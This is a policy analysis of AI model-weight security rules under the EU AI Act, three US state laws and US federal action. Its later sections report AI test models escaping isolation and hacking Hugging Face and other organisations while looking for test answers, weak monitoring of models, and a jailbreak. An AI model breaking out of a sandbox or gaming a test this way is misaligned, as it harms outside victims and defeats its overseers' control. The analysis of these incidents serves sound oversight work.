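Article 55 of the AI Act covers developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three state laws. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer that rents its machines must therefore ensure, usually by contract, that its cloud provider properly secures the building that houses them.

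The Act doesn't define "adequate". A developer can show that it complies by following an approved code of practice or, once one exists, a European technical standard. It can also use other appropriate methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but it then has to convince the Commission that they are good enough.

The code is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025. The independent experts who led drafting of its safety and security chapter call it a voluntary tool in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

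A developer that signs the code must set a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. The developer must also consider what its models can do now and what they are likely to be able to do later. The code does not mention foreign intelligence services, so a developer has to include one only if it judges that the service is likely to target it.

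The final code names no security level and mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance against which a developer might compare its protections. An earlier draft was apparently more specific. An undated edition of METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a template for developers from an organisation that evaluates AI models, called for protections that meet at least RAND's SL3. That edition is probably the older version, based on the code's third draft, that METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) mentions.

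SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and the final code covers both kinds of attacker. But RAND also specified how many people and how much time and money these attackers might have, and the code doesn't. Its phrase "non-state external threats" could therefore mean a well-funded gang or a lone amateur.

### What a signatory has to put in place

The code makes up for some of this vagueness with a list of protections. A signatory must adopt each one or show that an alternative achieves the same objective. The list includes:

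- a register of every device and location that stores the weights, with alerts if anyone copies them to a device the company does not manage
- strong encryption for stored weights and, "as appropriate", hardware that protects them while they are in use
- a limit on how many people can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface, and a review of permissions at least every six months
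- background checks on staff who might gain access to the weights
- checks of the training data for signs of tampering
- isolated environments that stop a model from copying itself out
- frequent simulated attacks, and a security team that responds to alarms.

These measures belong to different levels of RAND's scale. Requiring a second proof of identity at sign-in, which is also on the list, belongs to SL1, while protecting weights in use belongs to SL4. A developer that carried out the whole list thoroughly would be well protected against criminals.

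However, the qualifications give signatories wide discretion to do less. A signatory needs regular outside security reviews only if it decides its own expertise is inadequate. It can also introduce the protections in stages as its models become more capable.

Like the US Diffusion rule, the code exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download. A company whose model is slightly less capable than the best open model can therefore drop these protections, even though an attacker might still want to tamper with the model's weights.

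### The Commission's powers

Developers of new models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August 2026.

For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine of 3% is $600 million. Without the fine, the hypothetical developer described earlier would lose a net $200 million by buying better security. With it, the developer would have a financial reason to buy if it expected refusing to carry more than a one-in-three chance of the maximum fine.

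The code also gives the Commission much of the information it needs. By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it must normally give the EU's AI Office a report on its Security Goal, its protections and any outside security reviews. The signatory may black out only what national security laws require. If its model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights, it must report this within five days of learning of it and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The public gets much less, since signatories have to publish summaries only where they help to assess or reduce the risks.

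The first test of these powers may come soon. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems, as in the Hugging Face breach. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

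Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing beyond the Act's reach. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in "real world conditions". A developer can argue that it was running an internal test and never meant to involve anyone else. The Commission can reply that a test that ends inside another company's live systems took place in real world conditions, whatever the developer intended. It can also point to the code, whose signatories are expected to protect a model throughout its life, but this argument is weaker because a voluntary code cannot extend the law.

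A frontier developer's most valuable weights often belong to models it has not released. If the exemption covers everything that happens before release, the Act may not protect those weights when a thief would gain the most from them.

### Three states with almost the same text

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The New York and Illinois laws follow SB 53 closely, in places word for word.

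The main duties in all three states fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, counting their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework describes how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

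SB 53 does not define "unreleased", but the term most naturally covers any weights the public cannot download, including those of a model that customers use over the internet. The law also doesn't specify what the security practices should be or which attackers they should stop.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the phrase about weights but requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's looser wording.

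| | EU AI Act and code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Duty on weights | Protect them adequately | Publish a plan and follow it | Publish a detailed plan and follow it | Publish a plan and follow it |
| Deadline to report a theft | 5 days, for signatories | 15 days, only if someone dies or is injured | 72 hours, only if someone dies or is injured | 72 hours, only if someone dies or is injured |
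| Outside audit | Security reviews in some cases, for signatories | None | None | Every year |
| Largest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Start | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; plans and audits from January 2028 |

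The state laws require developers to "implement" the frameworks they publish, so a developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. Before these laws, a developer could abandon a published promise with little legal risk. It can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

The Illinois statute supports a narrower reading than the one in Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, which says that developers will have to adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access from January 2027. The duty to have a plan begins a year later, and each company chooses its own safeguards.

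### Thefts that nobody has to report

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report a "critical safety incident". Stealing or altering a model's weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A foreign intelligence service could copy a model and use it quietly for months without injuring anyone, and the developer would not have to report the theft to the state during that time. The duty would apply if the thief later caused a catastrophe, but the report would then be of little use as a warning.

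Two other kinds of incident might occasionally cover a theft, though neither describes an ordinary burglary or the bribery of an engineer. One is harm from a catastrophic risk, which these laws define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model does certain things, such as carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

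New York's original law defined an incident more broadly than California's. The compromise or release of model weights counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. New York later adopted California's definition but kept the 72-hour deadline.

Requiring a confidential report of each confirmed theft of frontier weights would give governments evidence they now lack. It would place little burden on companies, because such thefts should be very rare. There is a reasonable case for limiting reports of lesser incidents, since officials who receive one for every suspicious sign-in will miss the important ones, and each report is another sensitive document that a thief might want.

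Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the main penalty clauses in the California and New York laws apply only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that trained a frontier model could fail to report a fatal incident without being fined under those clauses.

These laws mostly do not cover cloud providers. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that a company that only hosts other developers' models does not count as a frontier developer in New York. Google has to publish a plan for its own models, but not for the Anthropic models it hosts. Anthropic's plan might describe its provider's protections, but the law does not expressly require this.

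### The stricter bills that failed

A year before SB 53, California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers of covered models to take reasonable technical, physical and administrative precautions against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, report the theft of weights within 72 hours whether or not anyone had been hurt, and be able to shut a model down completely.

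SB 1047 would also have covered companies that run large computing clusters, making it the only one of these state measures to put duties directly on cloud providers. If a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether it planned to train one, and be able to cut off its access. These duties would have applied regardless of the customer's nationality, unlike the federal proposal of January 2024, which covered only foreign customers.

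Newsom objected, among other things, that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 does little to address that objection, because it also defines frontier models by the computing used to train them. It instead addresses the complaint that the earlier bill required too much of developers. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53.

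New York's law went through a similar change. The legislature's original bill required reasonable cybersecurity protections, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing models that they themselves judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the law into line with California's.

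Hochul's objection had merit. Courts routinely apply the word "reasonable", but they can usually compare a company's conduct with an established practice. Specialists still disagree about what a frontier developer needs above SL3, so a company might not learn what the law required until it lost a case. The objection is much weaker for basic protections on which experts largely agree, such as a second proof of identity. A legislature worried about vagueness could have specified those protections, but New York and California removed the general duty without setting a minimum in its place.

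### What happens to a weak plan

Suppose a developer with revenue of $20 billion publishes a short security plan and follows it exactly. It keeps its model weights on company servers, requires two-factor authentication for its engineers, and reviews its own security once a year. It does no background checks and doesn't limit outgoing data. Then a criminal gang bribes an engineer, who copies the weights, and nobody is hurt in the first month.

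California could probably do very little. The company published a plan and followed it. It made no misleading statement as long as it never claimed that the plan would stop a criminal gang. It would not have to report the theft until someone was injured. The attorney general could fine the company if the plan skipped one of the ten required subjects, but not for addressing weights poorly.

New York could do slightly more. Its financial regulator will set up an office to oversee the law, and the office could object that the plan is not detailed enough, but the company could respond by describing its weak protections in more detail. DWT notes that the regulator may write rules to carry out the law and has enforced cybersecurity rules on financial companies for almost a decade. The regulator might try to use its rulemaking power to set a minimum level of protection, but developers would probably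 challenge such a rule in court because the statute is mainly about disclosure.

In Illinois, from 2028, an auditor would check whether the developer had followed the law and its own plan, which this developer had. The auditor's report must include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, so a conscientious auditor might point out the missing background checks. That could embarrass the company into adding them, but the state could not fine it for refusing.

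The European Commission could act before the theft. If the company had signed the code, the AI Office would already have the company's security report and could see that several listed protections were missing. The Commission could demand changes, restrict the model or impose a fine. If the company had not signed, the Commission could still argue that the company's security was not "adequate". The company would dispute that, and no court has yet interpreted the word. After the theft, a signatory would have five days to report it.

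SB 1047 would have let California sue the company for failing to take reasonable precautions. For a violation that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. The maximum would have been $100 million for a model trained with $1 billion of computing.

If a second developer promises protection against foreign intelligence services and falls slightly short, it breaks the law in all three states, while the first company, with much weaker security, does not. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to cut ambitious promises from a plan. Publicity creates the opposite incentive, because customers and journalists can compare companies' plans, and a very weak plan would look bad.

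The fines are too small to change either company's decision. The first developer would be $200 million worse off if it bought the extra protection, and California's fines would not reach that amount until the company had committed 200 separate violations. Most of the incentive has to come from reputation, the threat of a lawsuit over actual harm and the company's own conscience.

### The case for starting with publication

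*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a US think tank, argues that governments should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. On this view, a legislature should first require companies to explain what they do, then hold them to it. The draft SL5 standard supports part of this argument, since its writers expect to revise it significantly.

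*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes an evidence dilemma in which governments may entrench bad policies if they act too early but leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. California's SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. Companies design their own protections and disclose information about them, and the government checks those disclosures.

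California has only weak powers to check whether developers follow their plans. The state's emergency services office receives incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. But SB 53 doesn't give the office a right to inspect a data centre, interview engineers or demand proof that a company follows its plan, so it mostly has to rely on what developers tell it and on whistleblowers, whom the law protects from retaliation. Ziosi and co-authors call SB 53 a first step and accept that California needs stronger ways to assess developers and has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

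Publication also works less well for security than for other kinds of safety. A developer can publish the results of a test for dangerous knowledge without much risk, but a detailed account of how it guards its weights would help a thief. All three states therefore let companies redact what they must to protect their cybersecurity. These redactions are justified, but they may leave the public knowing least about the part of the plan that deals with theft.

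### What METR found behind the public version

METR's review of 20 October 2026 shows how much such omissions can matter. METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed little risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against the company's intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

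METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer or official who read only the published report could therefore have overestimated that monitoring, even if everything in the report was true.

The review covered one company and concerned models misbehaving, not the theft of weights, so it is not evidence that Anthropic's weights are poorly protected. Anthropic also let an outside organisation see the withheld material and publish its criticism, so readers may know more about its weaknesses than about a more secretive rival's. But the same difficulty applies to security plans, and companies have even better reasons to withhold details of those.

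### Would an Illinois audit have caught it?

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had wanted audits in the California and New York laws too, but audits were dropped from both. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the requirement a significant new obligation.

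The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents. It may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on what it finds. With this access, it could see the kind of material that changed METR's mind. It could also tell the public if a company had failed to carry out its plan. Nobody in California has the same power to check whether a company has carried out its plan.

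Several features could weaken the audit. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as under FedRAMP. The developer can also forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes, which protects secrets but makes the auditor's work harder to check afterwards. State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copy too.

Qualified auditors may also be scarce. The law calls for auditors to have experience with specialists in the safety of frontier models, but doesn't mention security expertise. According to MultiState, the delay until 2028 gives the profession about a year and a half to develop.

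The larger limitation is that the auditor checks the company against its own plan. Illinois could change that by asking auditors whether the plan would stop a particular kind of attacker, such as the criminal syndicates and insiders covered by SL3. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would go partway. Under the bill, licensed auditors would judge whether a developer's measures against catastrophic risks are adequate, but state laws on model development would be suspended for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Auditors need a standard for judging adequacy, and neither the three state laws nor the final European code sets a required level of security.

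## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI took nine days to find out. The security provisions of the European and state laws mostly protect a developer's models from outsiders, but in this case the models attacked an outside company.

### An attacker nobody could name

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use. Staff found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible.

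Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyze the more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial frontier models. The providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the team used an open-weight model on its own machines. OpenAI had relaxed similar filters for its test, so the attacking models worked under fewer restrictions than the commercial models the investigators had tried to use.

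On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that the company never meant to release. During a test of their hacking ability, the models looked for the answers on Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's chief executive said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A week later OpenAI said the models had also got into four accounts at four other services.

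Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives wanted more detail and that OpenAI at first promised a report without giving a date. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, along with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). According to the summary, the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own investigation the same day.

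### Isolation, monitoring and missed warnings

OpenAI had meant to keep the models off the internet during testing and had checked the isolated environment beforehand, but the models found flaws that nobody had known about. The lack of monitoring was a plainer failure, because OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour and ran it on many of its training runs, but not on these tests.

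OpenAI estimates that its monitoring as of August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because by August engineers already knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

Staff also missed earlier signs. In late May one team saw a model reach the internet when it should not have. On 5 July the security team opened an incident over a related problem, made repairs and let the tests resume, but its leaders did not grasp how significant the other team's observation was. An alert about intrusions into OpenAI's own network finally exposed the models on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

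OpenAI later found that the instructions and controls in its public product could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. But a rule could not simply require developers to keep every safeguard on during tests, because testing a model's most dangerous abilities means leaving some of those controls out. Isolation and monitoring are easier to require because they don't affect the model's abilities.

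### More victims, some of them unaware

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. That is about one incident for every 47,000 runs, but even a low rate leads to real breaches when a developer runs so many tests.

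These cases began when someone accidentally gave the models internet access (Defense One, 2026), a simpler mistake than OpenAI's. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion.

By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills 2026). That number is a poor guide to the damage, because some incidents may turn out to be trivial and even serious ones may not harm outsiders. The June breach of the Australian statistics portal, which OpenAI discovered only in August, is better evidence that the Hugging Face breach was not an isolated case.

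The breaches give a security standard a second purpose, protecting outsiders from the developer. The economic argument for a mandate is stronger for these breaches than for theft, because when a developer's model breaks into an outsider's network, the outsider bears the direct loss, and the developer suffers mainly if someone discovers the breach.

### The case for a narrow law

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, wants lawmakers to respond to what has actually gone wrong. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) argue that longstanding practices such as stronger isolation and monitoring could have prevented or mitigated the Hugging Face breach. They want any new law to close gaps in existing law, so that AI companies cannot take "unreasonable risks with the public's security".

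In November, *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) repeated the point, saying that some of the world's largest technology companies skipped basic precautions and that poor monitoring kept developers from detecting most of the incidents until long afterwards.

The evidence supports the EFF on monitoring. OpenAI had the monitoring tool and left it off. Anthropic's cases also fit the argument, since checking whether a test machine can reach the internet is a very old precaution. The claim about isolation is less certain. OpenAI's environment failed through previously unknown flaws that a more conventional attacker might never have found. Stronger isolation would have meant more barriers, but nobody can say whether the models would have stopped.

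The complaint about vagueness that New York's governor made is weaker against a ban on "unreasonable" risks here, because courts can compare a developer's tests with decades of practice in isolating and monitoring dangerous software.

### OpenAI asks California for more

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

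Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said competitors might not be able to absorb the cost as OpenAI can. The request could therefore help OpenAI keep its lead, even if the company also wants to prevent a catastrophe. It could also help OpenAI look responsible to regulators and investors a month after its own models caused the problem.

OpenAI says that its new controls have required substantial engineering and delayed its research, and in August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Because OpenAI has already done much of this work, a mandate would burden it less than a rival that had not started. But an amendment that kept SB 53's revenue threshold would exempt start-ups, so the rivals most at risk would be companies just above the threshold.

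A rule could require developers to detect and stop any model that attacks outside systems, without specifying how. Rivals could then find cheaper ways to comply, so the rule would favour OpenAI less than one modelled on OpenAI's own software.

### The Federal Trade Commission steps in

The United States can act without a new statute because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), its main consumer-protection agency, already has power over unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers in a way that matters to them. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

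On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency uses such demands to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency had launched the wider investigation that summer. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that individuals at other AI companies had received such demands.

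These powers fill part of the gap left by the end of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had to rely on companies to cooperate. The FTC can compare what a developer told customers about its safeguards with its internal documents. It can also impose something close to a standard on a single company. Its settlements over poor data security have often required companies to undergo outside assessments every two years for 20 years.

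However, this power would be hard to apply to the Hugging Face breach. The main victim was a business, so the FTC would have to show an injury to consumers or persuade a court to treat the business as a consumer. A deception case depends on what the developer promised, so, like the state laws, it can favor developers that promise less. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order.

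Vague security orders can also fail in court. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it demanded a reasonable security programme without specifying what the company had to do. A written standard for isolating and monitoring AI tests would make an order against a developer easier to defend.

An agency with this much discretion can also choose its targets. Anthropic had warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi (2026) writes in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the demand for testimony appears to bear this out. The FTC says it will pursue others, so it is too early to call its approach one-sided. Anthropic also said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. With a published standard, every developer would at least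 know in advance what the government expected.

### Would the victims sue?

A company that suffers a breach can sue the developer for negligence, but it has to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that the failure caused a loss. Hugging Face would have better evidence than most victims, because OpenAI has published a detailed account of what it missed. But American courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses, such as the cost of rebuilding servers. Hugging Face also has reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which has worked with it on the investigation and given it special access to OpenAI's models for cyber defence.

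Most victims would have less evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that monitoring a series of tests costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $50 million breach at another company by 5 percentage points. The monitoring prevents an expected loss of $2.5 million, so a careful developer would pay for it. But if only one victim in three discovers the breach and wins compensation, the monitoring saves the developer only about $830,000 in expected damages, so it is cheaper not to monitor.

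The one-in-three figure is borrowed from Anthropic's disclosure, in which one of the three organisations had noticed the breach. A duty to notify victims promptly would bring the developer's expected damages closer to the harm it causes, while leaving it free to decide how to run its tests. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed breaches, but a company that expects to pay for every breach it reports has a motive to search its records less thoroughly.

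As with theft, the largest harms could exceed what a developer can pay. In a law review article on negligence and its alternatives, Ramakrishnan examines how the prospect of insolvency affects a company's incentive to take care. A House draft described in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* would make lawsuits easier to win, but a bankrupt company still could not pay the full damages.

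Fear of an FTC case or a lawsuit may make a developer more careful beforehand, and the FTC can in principle act against a practice that is likely to cause injury, even if it hasn't yet. But both depend heavily on somebody learning what happens inside a private test. In this case, the subpoenas went out three months after the breach. Under a mandate with inspections, an inspector who looked at the test while it was still being planned could have found the missing monitoring.

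### How far one breach supports a standard

The breach is strong evidence for the modest claim that a rich developer with skilled staff ran a dangerous test without a safeguard it already had, and that another company bore part of the harm. Anthropic's review and the Australian case make it hard to dismiss this as one company's bad luck.

The breach is much weaker evidence that developers need the strictest controls. The known damage at Hugging Face was limited, and the company detected and contained the intrusion itself. OpenAI then tightened its security before any regulator ordered it to, which suggests that embarrassment has some effect. Opponents of a mandate can fairly say that the companies are learning, but the first lesson came from harm to another company, and a more capable model might do far more damage before anyone noticed.

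No existing AI security standard fitted the case well. RAND's levels grade a company by the attackers it can keep out. The draft SL5 standard's fully isolated network might have kept the models away from Hugging Face, but the draft also lets AI systems run experiments in less protected environments outside that network. Signatories of the European code must stop a model from copying itself out of their systems, but this would do little to protect another company from a model that attacks it without leaving. The AI Act's research exemption may also exclude such tests altogether. The closest match is NIST's general catalogue, which includes controls on network connections and monitoring, but US law does not generally require AI developers to follow it.

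A better-fitting standard could draw on OpenAI's fixes. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses software tools in training of this kind or in tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An auditor could check both rules against the company's logs. Neither rule requires the developer to notify the affected company, so a legislature would have to add that duty.

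## Washington's choice between voluntary review and mandatory standards

Congress has not enacted that duty or any general security standard for AI developers. In 2026 the Trump administration asked developers to let officials examine their models before release. When officials became alarmed about one company's models, they used export law to restrict those models. Members of both parties have proposed binding rules instead, but their bills differ on whether the government should inspect the model, the company that built it, or both.

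### What the June order asks of developers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to write a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for those models. Under it, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

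In May, Trump had cancelled a signing event for an earlier version of the order. According to PBS, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reports that the earlier draft had set a 90-day review period.

The order's bar on mandatory licensing is narrow. Officials cannot use the section on frontier models as authority to require a licence or permit for new models, but they keep any powers other laws give them, and the bar does not bind Congress. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

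Most of the remaining provisions concern the government's own computers and the search for flaws in widely used software. One of the order's stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft, but it imposes no security requirements on the companies that hold the most valuable AI models.

Outsiders cannot easily judge the framework because the administration had still not published it by 13 October. On that date, Conner listed basic open questions: which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported in August that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy while officials and companies worked on secret safety measures. Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, since publishing them would help attackers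 and let developers train for them, but there is much less reason to keep the rules on who must do what secret.

Diana Kelley, the security chief of a software company, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* that voluntary programmes work only when they "create real accountability". She cited the reporting of software flaws, which matured once companies set up reporting channels, timelines for dealing with reports and legal protection for the people who made them. The public cannot tell whether an unpublished framework has similar measures.

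### Testing a model does not secure it

Officials who review a model under the order try to determine what it could do in the wrong hands, while a security standard addresses how easily it could be stolen. Suppose NSA testers find that a model can break into power companies' networks, and the developer agrees to add filters that block such requests. Because the filters run on the developer's servers, a spy who copies the weights can run the model without them, and even an excellent review would not have prevented the theft.

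Review also comes too late to secure the weights, because it takes place in the last weeks before a release, and the weights are worth stealing as soon as training ends, often earlier. A developer may never submit a model that it keeps for its own staff. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was an internal model of this kind, and the breach happened during testing.

Reviews can still help to set security requirements. If officials know that one model could help to disable a power grid and another could not, they can ask for stronger protection for the first and spare the second model's developer the cost. But reviewers need access to the model, which gives foreign intelligence services more people to bribe or deceive. The order therefore makes the government's access subject to rules on cybersecurity and insider threats.

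### How the government took two models offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive work.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality on the spot, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos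 Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers had found one. Anthropic tested it and concluded that less capable models already on the market could produce the same results, but still trained a new filter to block the technique. As a result, harmless requests from programmers are blocked more often.

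On 26 June the department let roughly 100 trusted companies and federal agencies, by Mills's count, use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

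The episode shows that the government can act within hours, which would have been very valuable if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared. But export law was poorly suited to the problem. The letter kept Anthropic's foreign engineers from using Fable 5 while working on the repair, but it didn't stop an American criminal from using the model. After the partial approval, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) also reported that no one outside the talks knew what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government.

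At the administration's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had approved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". Two leading developers were waiting for official approval within a month of an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing.

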